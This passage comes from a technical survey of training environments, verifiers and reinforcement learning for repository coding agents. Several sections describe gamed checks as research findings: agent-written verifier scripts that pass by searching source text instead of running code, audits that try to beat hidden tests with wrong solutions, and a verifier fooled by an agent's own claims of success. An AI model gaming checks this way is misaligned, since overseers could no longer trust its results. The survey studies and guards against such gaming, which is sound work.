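A description can also leave out something the tests require, such as the name of a new function. A model that solves the problem but names the function differently will then fail. KwaiKAT therefore rewrites every description to include the expected behaviour and the names the solution must use. This makes grading fairer, but it also makes the tasks less like real issues, whose writers rarely know what a new function will be called.

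In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the process by first setting up one working version of each repository and then introducing bugs into it. A bug became a task if it made at least one existing test fail, and the original code served as the solution. One environment can support hundreds of tasks, so 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories fit in 295 gigabytes. The project cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work. That budget covered written descriptions for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Describing the rest would have cost roughly another $1,000 at the reported 2.54 cents each.

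The collections compare as follows.

| Collection | Source of tasks | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Reported cost or storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real issues | 2,438 | 11 | Python | 200 hours of labour, 6 TB |
| SWE-rebench | Real issues | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python | – |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Real issues | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 | 26,400 computing hours, 26.4 TiB |
| R2E-Gym | Commits | 8,135 | 10 in the 4,578-task training subset | Python | 4 TB for the subset |
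| SWE-smith | Inserted bugs | 50,137 | 128 | Python | $1,360, 20 hours of labour, 295 GB |
| Scale-SWE | Pull requests, with generated descriptions and some generated tests | 100,000 | 5,200 | Python | – |

Yang and colleagues made bugs in several ways and tested how useful each kind was for training. For each kind, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 507 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix the bugs, then measured the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

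| How the bug was made | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserted a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 5.7% |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 8.8% |
| A script made a random edit, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | Nothing | 8.6% |
| A model undid an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 9.2% |

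Asking a model directly for a bug was cheap and often worked, but it produced the least useful training data. The other three methods' scores are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of almost two points. The random edits did surprisingly well given that they cost nothing to produce.

Inserted bugs are less varied than real ones. Zhao and colleagues had a language model sort the bugs in several collections into ten types. SWE-smith's bugs were largely logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and few were mismatches in how one part of a program calls another, probably in part because most of SWE-smith's methods edit a single function. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on 13,407 real fixes to make inserted bugs more realistic. Evaluators considered the bugs from its two versions more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a fairly modest preference.

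Inserted bugs also tend to be small, with a median of five edited lines in SWE-smith. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that trained a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, describes a way to create larger tasks. An agent removes an entire feature and its tests from a working repository, and the model must rebuild the feature. Hidden tests check the feature's behaviour and should accept different designs. Removing every trace of a feature is difficult, so Reflection had other agents search the finished environment for surviving copies of the code and try to use them to pass the tests.

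### SWE-Universe

SWE-Universe, built by Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, is much larger than the other collections. Chen and colleagues gathered 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They removed those with very large changes or no tests and prioritized those linked to issues, which left about a million candidates. These yielded 717,122 environments. Another 90,571 came from 2025 pull requests without linked issues, whose titles and descriptions served as the task. The total is 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories. Python accounts for a quarter of the environments, followed by JavaScript and TypeScript, Go, Java and Rust.

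For each pull request, an agent installs the software and writes a verifier script. It has one tool for running commands and two for switching the repository between its buggy and fixed versions. The script must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. Otherwise, the agent learns what went wrong and tries again, for up to about 100 turns. This self-correction raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on pull requests held out for testing.

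An agent can meet this condition without running the software. For the scikit-rf bug, a script could search the source file for the corrected line, `y[y == 1.]`, which would fail before the fix and pass after it. Used as a reward, though, the script would reject a correct solution written differently and accept a patch that contained the line in a comment.

Chen and colleagues call this hacking. In their examples, they rejected a script for a Scala project that searched for expected pieces of code. They accepted a script that ran the developers' own tests for a JavaScript login bug, and another that ran new tests an agent had written for a Python font library. A language model checks each script for code searches while the agent is still working, so the agent can replace a bad script instead of losing the whole task.

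The team tested several models as builders on 320 pull requests, divided evenly among eight language groups.

| Model | Script tells buggy from fixed | Script also runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Next-80A3, trained for this work | 82.50% | 78.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.00% | 77.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.62% | 75.62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.50% | 69.69% |

Without the detector, Claude Sonnet 4 would have looked like the best builder, even though its scripts for a tenth of the pull requests were hacks. The specially trained Qwen model beat Claude Opus 4.5 by only two pull requests, but it is small and therefore much cheaper to run a million times. It succeeded on 85% of Python tasks but only 57.5% of C or C++ tasks.

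In full production, 75.9% of builds succeeded, which is a better guide to the method's yield than the 94% from the held-out set. The hacking check can establish that a script runs the code, but not that the tests measure what the issue requires. Generated tests carry an extra risk because the agent that writes them can look at the developers' fix and may test details that a different correct solution would not share.

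*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of fault in tasks for command-line agents. One agent wrote both the solution and the tests, so both could follow a convention that the instructions never mentioned. The solution then passed, and the before-and-after check did not detect the fault. A second agent examined the tasks that no model had solved and identified 94, about 2% of the collection, as badly designed rather than difficult.

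### Judging the finished tasks

Chen and colleagues found that some SWE-Universe tasks had vague descriptions, unsuitable containers or tests that did not match the description. They built a judge that rates a task as good or bad from its description, container and tests. Its ratings matched human labels 78.72% of the time.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 tasks are good and that the judge has this accuracy on both good and bad tasks. It would accept 551 good tasks and 64 bad ones. This would raise the share of good tasks from 70% to 90% but discard 149 good tasks.

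The judge is less suitable for comparing collections. If a share q of the tasks is good and the judge is right with probability a, the share it rates as good is

q·a + (1 − q)(1 − a)

Chen and colleagues conclude that SWE-Universe matches SWE-rebench in quality while being 38 times as large, but the judge's errors could hide a moderate difference. If the judge is right 78.72% of the time on both good and bad tasks, a collection with 70% good tasks appears to have 61.5%, and one with 60% appears to have 55.7%, so a real difference of ten points appears as less than six.

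Accuracy also means little without knowing how many of the labelled tasks were good. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an issue was clear, and it was right on 79% of 413 examples. Answering "clear" every time would have been right on 80%, because 329 of the issues were clear. Accuracy was lower for predicting whether the tests were sound, at 67%, but always giving the more common answer would have been right only 56% of the time.

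SWE-rebench V2 uses three language models to screen issues and rejects an issue if any of them labels it too vague. It chose the prompt by testing candidates on issues that people had already rated. With a single model, this prompt was right 83% of the time when it labeled an issue vague, but it found only 10% of the vague ones. Using three models should catch more, but many vague tasks probably remain.

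Four doctoral students checked 100 tasks from Scale-SWE, the collection by Zhao and colleagues, and judged 94 to have a correct environment, description and tests. Allowing for sampling error, the share of correct tasks in the whole collection could be from about 87% to 97%, which would leave 3,000 to 13,000 faulty tasks out of 100,000.

Reflection's audits go further by trying to prove that a task is faulty. After language models have reviewed the description, solution and tests, two agents examine the remaining tasks:

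- The ambiguity judge looks for correct solutions that the tests would reject. Where practical, it writes one and runs it.
- The verifier-strength judge lists what the description requires before it sees the hidden tests. It then tries to write an incomplete or wrong solution that passes.

A working counterexample is much stronger evidence than a model's assessment of a test. Failing to find one doesn't prove the task sound, since the agent may not have generated the right program.

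### Number against quality

Training results suggest adding more tasks of the same kind has limited value. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful attempts at tasks from three collections, using the same teacher model and procedure each time. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 54.8% with SWE-Gym and 54.6% with SWE-smith, which has 20 times as many tasks. It scored 64.0% with Scale-SWE.

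Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that real tasks are worth more than a large number of artificial ones. But Scale-SWE also has 40 times as many repositories as SWE-smith and far more tasks than SWE-Gym, so its advantage could come from variety. Yang and colleagues tested variety on its own by always using 700 training examples but drawing them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Each doubling of the number of repositories raised scores by roughly the same amount. Making the tasks harder had no consistent effect.

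Generated task descriptions, at least, seem to do little harm. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 attempts at real GitHub issues and another on 400 attempts at tasks with generated descriptions. The first scored 28.0% and the second 27.8%.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, which hides many faults. If a test rejects every correct solution, the task contributes no training examples. In reinforcement learning, the same task wastes rollouts, and a test that accepts wrong solutions rewards them directly.

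Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks labelled as clean with tasks flagged for problems such as unstated names or missing outside information, matching the groups by language and size of change. Within three attempts, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks and 6% of the flagged ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%. Some of the flagged tasks may be harder for other reasons, but most would have given these models no useful training signal. The team did not train a model on either group.

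Reflection began with several million tasks across all subjects, including mathematics and web search, and kept just under one million. Its sources included SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. It found that existing open-source environments needed extensive filtering for quality and difficulty. It has not published a comparison of training with and without the audits, so their benefit is unknown.

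Strict filtering can discard good tasks along with bad ones, which is a reason to build a large collection. In one of its reviews, Reflection asks a model three questions about each task, three times each, and rejects the task after a single negative answer. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good task, only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of good tasks would pass. A team with 800,000 environments can absorb that loss more easily than one with 2,438.

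## Training agents that work in a repository over many steps

Once a repository task has a working environment, a model can attempt it as an agent and receive a reward. A scaffold runs each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model reads before choosing its next command. Each such exchange is called a turn, and a single attempt, or rollout, can contain more than a hundred turns.

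### One rollout

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's attempt to fix a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays of data. The library's `swap_dims()` method should return a changed copy of a dataset, but it also changed the original. After reading the issue, the agent searched the codebase for the method's name on turn 4 and requested an outline of a relevant file on turn 8. By turn 22 it had followed the calls to a helper method that returned an existing object instead of a copy, so later changes affected the original too. The agent solved the task in 57 turns.

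During a rollout, an agent like this can also edit files and run the project's tests or write its own. It receives its reward only after it submits a patch and the grader runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on it.

Unlike writing a single contest program, working in a repository takes many steps, and each action can change the conditions for the next. If the agent makes a temporary edit to a file on turn 30 and doesn't undo it, a test on turn 40 runs on the edited code and may fail misleadingly.

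The output of these commands also fills the context, the text that the model can read at once. When Song and colleagues ran the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.1, its context peaked at an average of 55,400 tokens per task, although the model wrote only 18,700 tokens. Replacing older turns with summaries cut the peak to 28,500 tokens without lowering the score. Summarizing did not help the group's own 32-billion-parameter agent, perhaps because a smaller model uses summaries less well.

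The reward is also far less informative about each action. Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, the discovery on turn 22 of the xarray attempt would get the same credit as a pointless search.

### Imitating successful attempts first

An agent that almost never succeeds provides little reward signal for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the starting model for SWE-Master, resolved only 6.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Song and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on successful rollouts by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6.

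The stronger models attempted each training task three to 12 times. The team kept attempts that passed the tests, used at most 100 turns and 80,000 tokens, and contained no malformed commands. They also dropped tasks that the stronger models always or never solved, which left 12,567 attempts. SFT on these raised the score to 57.8%, compared with 54.2% without the difficulty filter.

During SFT, the team computed the loss only on tokens the agent wrote, so the model was not trained to predict test logs and file listings, which the environment supplies. The team also excluded tool output from the reinforcement learning loss. Raising the probability of an error message in a successful rollout does not teach the agent how to respond to it.

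### Rollouts that run out of time

During reinforcement learning, SWE-Master limited each rollout to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts reached a limit before the agent submitted anything, and in many of these the agent kept writing and revising its own tests. When Song and colleagues graded the unsubmitted patches, 24.3% were correct. A reward of zero would have penalized the rollouts with correct patches as if the agent had failed to fix the bug.

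They changed the training system so that it submits whatever patch exists when a rollout reaches a limit. If that patch passes, the reward is 0.5 instead of 1. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ i} Rⱼ

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. Unlike the usual GRPO formula, this one does not divide by the standard deviation, to avoid giving tasks different weights according to their difficulty. Suppose that one of four rollouts submits a correct patch, one runs out of time with a correct patch, and two submit wrong patches.

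| Rollout | Advantage if running out of time earns 0 | Advantage with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a correct patch | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Runs out of time with a correct patch | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Submits a wrong patch (each of two) | −0.33 | −0.50 |

A correct attempt that the agent doesn't submit earns half credit, so training still encourages it, but less than a submitted one. After each command, the agent also sees how many turns remain, which should help it decide when to stop.

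DeepSWE, by Luo, Jain and colleagues (2025), handled the same problem by leaving unfinished rollouts out of the update, as DAPO and DeepCoder did. When Song and colleagues tried this with SWE-Master, the average reward kept falling and training eventually collapsed. They suggest the two projects' starting points explain the difference. DeepSWE used no SFT and trained on the easier tasks in R2E-Gym, while SWE-Master had already learned from long attempts at more varied tasks. Another possible reason is that leaving out unfinished rollouts removes any penalty for never submitting.

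A rollout can also fail because its container does not start. SWE-Master excludes these rollouts from training, since these failures are unrelated to the agent's choices.

### Credit for individual turns

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) describes a training method that combines the loss turn by turn to allow for differences in turn length. An agent might write 2,000 tokens of reasoning on one turn and a 20-token command on the next. If every token had equal weight, the long turn would count 100 times as much. The method changes how much each turn counts, but the test result still determines whether the whole rollout receives a positive or negative signal.

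They also apply a KL penalty to each token separately. The penalty varies by token, but it measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy, not whether the token helped fix the bug.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *One Tool Is Enough*, reward something closer to the quality of individual steps. They trained RepoNavigator, an agent that locates the functions an issue requires developers to change but does not change them. Its reward is

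R = 0.5 · DICE + 0.5 · S

where S is the share of tool calls that succeed. DICE measures how well the agent's list of locations matches the functions changed in the gold patch, and equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the patch changes two functions and the agent names three, one of them correctly, DICE is 2/5 = 0.4. If nine of its ten tool calls also succeeded, the reward is 0.65.

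This reward worked better than rewarding the final list alone. It could have taught the agent to make only a few safe calls, but the number of successful calls rose during training and the total number of turns did not fall. However, the agent earns the same credit for any successful call, whether it looks up an irrelevant function or finds the faulty one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

SWE-Master's reinforcement learning used 32 tasks per step with four rollouts each. It raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 57.8% to 61.4%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had added 51.6 points. Filtering the SFT data by difficulty had also raised the score by 3.6 points.

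In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report scores before and after reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned small Qwen models on 5,000 successful attempts by a 32-billion-parameter model, then trained them on 1,600 SWE-smith tasks with eight rollouts each. They did this once with ordinary containers and once with a lighter system of their own. The results on SWE-bench Verified are as follows.

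| Model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master, 32 billion parameters | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| SWE-Master, 4 billion | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, containers | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, MiniSandbox | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, containers | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, MiniSandbox | 5.8% | 9.2% |

In these experiments, reinforcement learning added three to six points. That is a small part of SWE-Master's total improvement, but the weakest models solved over 50% more tasks than they had after SFT. All the runs started from models trained to imitate stronger ones, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning could achieve alone.

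DeepSWE started with Qwen3-32B, used only reinforcement learning for its agent training, and scored 42.2%. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, SWE-Lego, trained from the same Qwen model using only supervised fine-tuning, scored 52.6%. The two projects used different training tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. Imitation also requires a stronger model to copy, which DeepSWE did not need.

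Golubev and colleagues (2025) had also trained agents over long contexts and many turns, with rewards based on running the code.

After reinforcement learning, SWE-Master's agent took an average of 111 turns per task, up from about 94 after SFT, and ran more commands and made more edits. Its score rose as the turn limit increased from 25 to about 125, then levelled off. Some of the gain seems to come from making better use of a larger budget, as with DeepCoder's longer reasoning on contest problems.

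*Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a stage with much larger groups, in which each step ran 64 rollouts on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 1,024. Larger groups make it more likely that a hard task will produce both passes and failures, but they mean that each step covers fewer tasks. The agent had up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens.

The tasks came from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. The Nvidia team first ran the model 16 times on each task, then removed the tasks it always solved and a random 90% of those it never solved. Keeping the other 10% leaves some chance that the model will later solve tasks that seem impossible at first.

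This stage had little visible effect on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 49.8% before a separate stage of training on code repair, 50.8% after it, and 50.2% at the end of training. The agentic stage's contribution is uncertain because the paper gives no scores from immediately before and after it. The finished model scored well below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size that scored 69.2%, and the Nvidia team names stronger agentic reinforcement learning as a priority for future work.

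### Training different kinds of task apart

Training can raise an agent's average score while lowering its score on some kinds of task. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues found this when they trained one agent on a mixture of 6,723 repository tasks and tested it on 618 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger and more varied changes than SWE-bench Verified. The test tasks fell into three groups: 221 on services, data and security; 201 on applications that people use directly; and 196 on systems and developer tools. At some points in training, the agent scored higher than the starting model overall but lower on one group.

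They measure this with the gap

Δ_all − min Δ_c

where Δ_all is the overall gain and Δ_c is the gain in group c. Suppose that the three groups gain 6, 5 and −1 points. The overall score rises by about 3.5 points, but the gap is 4.5, because the last group got worse.

To avoid this, the team trained a separate expert for each group, all from the same starting model. They alternated reinforcement learning with SFT on each expert's own successful attempts. After each round of reinforcement learning, they chose new training tasks based on which tasks the expert could now solve. They then combined the experts into one model using on-policy distillation, as Nemotron-Cascade 2 also did, with the expert for each kind of task serving as the teacher.

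The combined model scored 86.19% on a later version of SWE-bench Pro, 4.57 points above the starting model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, it scored 71.78%, a gain of 3.89 points. No outside model supplied solutions, so the gains did not come from imitating a stronger model. However, the gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning, SFT and distillation, and comparing the combined model only with the starting model cannot show that separate training is better than training on everything together.

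Developers also train models on repository work separately from other subjects, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2's sequence of stages. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then agentic tasks, and then general tasks, with distillation between stages.

### Running thousands of environments

Each rollout needs its own copy of the repository, because two agents editing the same files would interfere with each other. The 1,024 rollouts in one Nemotron-Cascade 2 step would need 1,024 environments if they all ran at once. SWE-Master spread about 13,000 container images across several machines, separate from those running the model, so that a burst of tests would not slow down text generation.

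A few slow rollouts can delay a training update. Suppose 127 of 128 rollouts finish within 30 minutes and the last takes 90. If the trainer waits for the full batch, most of the hardware is idle for an hour. Strict on-policy training, which the Nvidia team chose for stability, requires this wait because each update must use rollouts from the current version of the model.

Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting some machines generate rollouts while others update the model. GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, was trained this way. The drawback is that a rollout may come from an older version of the model, or from several versions if the model changes before the rollout ends.

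Trainers can correct for such differences by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the same ratio that GRPO clips. When the ratio is extreme, the old rollout is a poor guide to what the current model would do. In Nemotron-Cascade 2's distillation stage, the generation and training software could assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so training ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 2.

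Better scheduling can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. *EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used earlier results to predict which tasks would produce different rewards within a group of rollouts. It filled half of each batch with these tasks and the other half with tasks from environments the model had seldom used. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher after 40 training steps with this method than at any point in 120 steps with randomly chosen tasks. The tasks involved tools such as reservation systems, so repository work might not show the same benefit.

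SWE-MiniSandbox reduces the disk space each environment needs. A container usually comes with an image of a whole file system, which can take up gigabytes. Yuan and colleagues instead give each task a private directory and use Linux kernel features to hide the machine's other files from it. The tasks share a Python installation, so each environment stores only the extra libraries it needs, typically about 100 megabytes. The system keeps these as compressed archives and unpacks them when a rollout starts, limiting how many it unpacks at once so that the disk doesn't become the bottleneck.

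For SWE-smith, this reduced storage from 295 gigabytes to 13.5. Preparing an environment for the 3-billion-parameter model took 24 seconds instead of 89. The similar scores in the earlier table suggest that the lighter system did not make training less effective. But its speed advantage depended on the load.

| Environments running at once | Average rollout, containers | Average rollout, MiniSandbox |
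|---|---|---|
| 64 on one machine | 350 seconds | 228 seconds |
| 128 on one machine | 361 seconds | 236 seconds |
| 256 on one machine | 431 seconds | 551 seconds |
| 256 on two machines | 416 seconds | 259 seconds |

MiniSandbox was slower than containers when 256 environments ran on one machine, because they competed for the disk and processors. It also isolates programs less strictly, so Yuan and colleagues consider it less suitable for untrusted or malicious code. Only about 20,000 of the 50,000 SWE-smith tasks worked with the default installation commands, and the team did not use the others for training. Projects that need special system software would still require containers.

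### Many tools or one

SWE-Master's basic agent has tools for running commands, editing files and submitting its work. It finds code mostly by searching for matching text. Song and colleagues added tools based on a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump to a function's definition or list every place that uses it. The xarray agent used these tools, while another agent that relied on text searches failed on the same bug after 91 turns.

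With the added tools, MiniMax-M2.1's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 68.4% to 70.4%, and its average number of turns fell from 82 to 77. GLM-4.7's score rose from 66.2% to 67.6%. SWE-Master needed further SFT to use the tools. It then took 92 turns instead of 111, but its score fell slightly, from 61.4% to 61.0%. The extra SFT may account for some of the drop in turns, since SFT on more examples had also shortened the agent's attempts before it had these tools.

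RepoNavigator has only one tool, which jumps to the definition of a name in the code. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different sets of tools, using reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. They measured the overlap between the functions the agent named and those in the gold patch, dividing the number of functions in both lists by the number in either.

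| Tools | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Jump only | 24.28% |
| Jump and repository structure | 24.00% |
| Jump, class search and function search | 21.44% |
| All four | 13.71% |

An untrained agent with only the jump tool scored 15.46%, higher than the trained agent with all four tools. Zhang and colleagues argue that extra tools give the model more unfamiliar commands to learn and more irrelevant code to look through. The jump tool limits the search to code connected to a starting point, which they supplied in the prompt, but a real issue may not contain such a clear starting point.

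After training, the 32-billion-parameter version of RepoNavigator, with its narrower search, found only 34% of the functions that needed changing, while RepoSearcher, which has several search tools, found 70%. RepoNavigator's list was more precise, with 37% of its entries correct compared with 20% of RepoSearcher's.

Better locations also led to only slightly more fixes when Zhang and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter version's results to a separate repair procedure. Reinforcement learning raised the overlap from 23.00% to 26.84%, but the share of issues resolved rose only from 14.74% to 15.03%.

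These results are consistent with SWE-Master's, because both projects found it useful to let the agent jump to definitions. The benefit of more tools probably depends on the model. MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 used a large set of tools without special training, while the much smaller Qwen model did best with a single tool.

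## Rewards that do not run the tests

Most pull requests never become training tasks because installing the project or running its tests often fails. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on Nvidia models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, notes that managing containers had limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 tasks. An execution-free reward scores a patch without running it, so a trainer could in principle use millions of pull requests, including those from projects that no longer install.

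A test verdict also carries little information. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that all passing attempts earn the same reward, however wasteful, and all failing attempts earn the same lower reward, even if the agent found the faulty function and made only a small mistake in the repair. An accurate score between 0 and 1 could distinguish these attempts, so GRPO could learn even from a group in which every attempt fails.

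### Similarity to the gold patch

The simplest execution-free reward compares the model's patch with the one the developers merged. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta with this rule:

- −1 if the answer is not in the required format
- otherwise, the textual similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1

A standard Python tool computes the similarity as

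similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of characters in matching stretches of text and T is the total number of characters in both patches.

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. The developers replace the faulty line with `return max(a, b)`. The table shows the formula applied to the new line alone.

| New line | Correct? | M | T | Similarity |
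|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(a, b)` | Yes | 16 | 32 | 1.00 |
| `return min(a, b)` | No | 14 | 32 | 0.88 |
| `return a if a > b else b` | Yes | 11 | 40 | 0.55 |

The wrong line differs from the gold patch by two letters and scores 0.88, while a correct line written differently scores 0.55. In a GRPO group containing only these two, the wrong line would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. A real patch also includes the deleted line and some surrounding code, which would raise both scores, but the wrong line's would still be higher.

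Each training prompt contained the issue and the full text of the files that the developers had changed, plus some related files that they hadn't. The model reasoned about the problem and wrote its edits in a single response, without tools. In 1,600 training steps, it wrote more than 800,000 answers, none of which needed a container.

The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but the system did run code to get this result. It generated 500 patches for each issue and ran up to 30 tests of its own to choose among them. With 20 patches per issue, it resolved 33.6%. A simpler experiment better shows what the training contributed. Given the right files and one attempt, the model resolved 34.8% of the issues, compared with 29.6% for a version fine-tuned on solutions derived from the same pull requests. The original model resolved 5.4%, largely because few of its answers were in the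 required format.

So the reward was useful on average, despite cases like the one in the table. Patches that resemble the gold patch probably tend to edit the right place in roughly the right way. Giving credit for partial similarity was essential, because when Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training. They acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring correct solutions that look different from the gold patch.

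*Nemotron-Cascade* tries to reduce this problem by comparing meaning instead of characters. A patch earns 1 if it is identical to the gold patch, 0 if it leaves the code unchanged and −1 if the system cannot parse it. Otherwise, the reward is the probability that Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model, assigns to "yes" when asked whether the two patches are similar in meaning. Such a model could recognise that `return a if a > b else b` does the same job as `return max(a, b)`.

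The measured benefit was small. In one experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, rewarding textual similarity raised the share of issues resolved from 38.8% to 41.2%, and rewarding judged similarity raised it to 42.3%. When the prompt contained exactly the right files, the results for the two rewards were within half a point of each other. In the full training sequence, the stage with judged similarity raised the final 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1%, and two 8-billion-parameter models gained over five points each. None of these experiments trained the same model with test results as the reward, so they don't show how much performance is lost by using either kind of similarity instead.

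### Models that estimate success

Comparison with a gold patch works only where one exists, so it cannot be used to choose among patches for a new issue. A learned verifier instead takes the issue, the agent's attempt and the resulting patch as input, and estimates whether the attempt succeeded.

Pan and colleagues built one of these alongside SWE-Gym. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,636 attempts, half of them successful, to answer YES or NO. The score of an attempt is

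s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 60% and NO a probability of 20%, for example, the score is 0.75. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Submitting the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised this to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of the issues, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

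Jain and colleagues compared a learned verifier with a test-based one on 26 attempts per issue. For the test-based verifier, they trained an agent to write new tests for each issue and also ran the project's existing tests. Their coding agent resolved 34.4% of the issues in one attempt. Choosing a patch with the test-based verifier raised this to 43.7%, and choosing with the learned verifier raised it to 42.8%. Combining the two gave 51.0%. The combined method kept the patches with the highest learned scores, ranked those by the number of tests they passed, and broke ties by learned score.

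The combination helps because the two verifiers make different mistakes. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so many patches tied. A few tests accepted wrong patches and rejected correct ones. The learned verifier rarely produces ties, but it relies heavily on the agent's commentary. When Jain and colleagues trained a verifier on the final patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the passages that most influenced the verifier were the agent's statements that its fix worked.

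In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a larger verifier on about 100,000 attempts by several models. It has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion at a time, and can read 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts in one test. When it chose from 32 attempts, SWE-RM raised the score of one Qwen coding model from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of a stronger one from 67.0% to 74.6%. A verifier based on generated tests reached 54.6% and 67.6% with the same two models.

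Learned verifiers still depend on running tests, because the YES and NO labels in their training data come from test results. A faulty test produces a faulty label, so Shum and colleagues limited this problem by dropping tasks that no attempt had solved, since the tests for those tasks might reject every correct patch.

### Predicting what the code would print

A learned verifier can replace the final test run, but an agent also runs code while it works. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces these runs too. An ordinary sandbox still handles file searches and edits, since they need no installed software. When the agent runs a program or a test, a language model predicts the printed output, any error messages and the exit code. After the agent submits its patch, another model writes a report predicting the hidden test results, then assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

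Sun and colleagues trained both simulators on output from real containers. Both simulators receive the gold patch, and the one that assigns the reward also receives the hidden tests. The agent receives neither. Giving the simulators this information is reasonable in training, where the tests themselves serve as an answer key.

The predictions are plausible but often wrong. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it worked with real output, 60.2% with output from a 72-billion-parameter simulator and 55.2% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller reward model agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of attempts. It accepted 77.0% of the correct patches, and 77.9% of the patches it accepted were correct.

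Together these figures imply that about 55% of the attempts were correct and that the model accepted roughly 27% of the wrong ones. Such a reward works much less well on hard tasks. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time and the error rates stay the same, the share of rewards that go to correct patches is

(0.05 × 0.77) / (0.05 × 0.77 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 13%

The reward model also chose among eight attempts by the group's own trained agent, which raised the agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%. Verifiers from other projects reached less than 60% on the same attempts, but they judge an attempt without the answer, while this reward model is given the gold patch and the hidden tests. No developer has these for an open issue, so nobody could reproduce the 68.2% on new work.

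Simulation makes more repositories available. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without having to install any of them, and used some in supervised fine-tuning. But their reinforcement learning used only tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, which already have containers.

### Why a good selector can be a poor reward

A system that chooses one patch from several uses only the top score, but reinforcement learning uses every score. Suppose two verifiers score the same four attempts at a task. The table gives their scores and the resulting GRPO advantages.

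| Attempt | Score from A | Advantage | Score from B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.99 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.65 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.11 |

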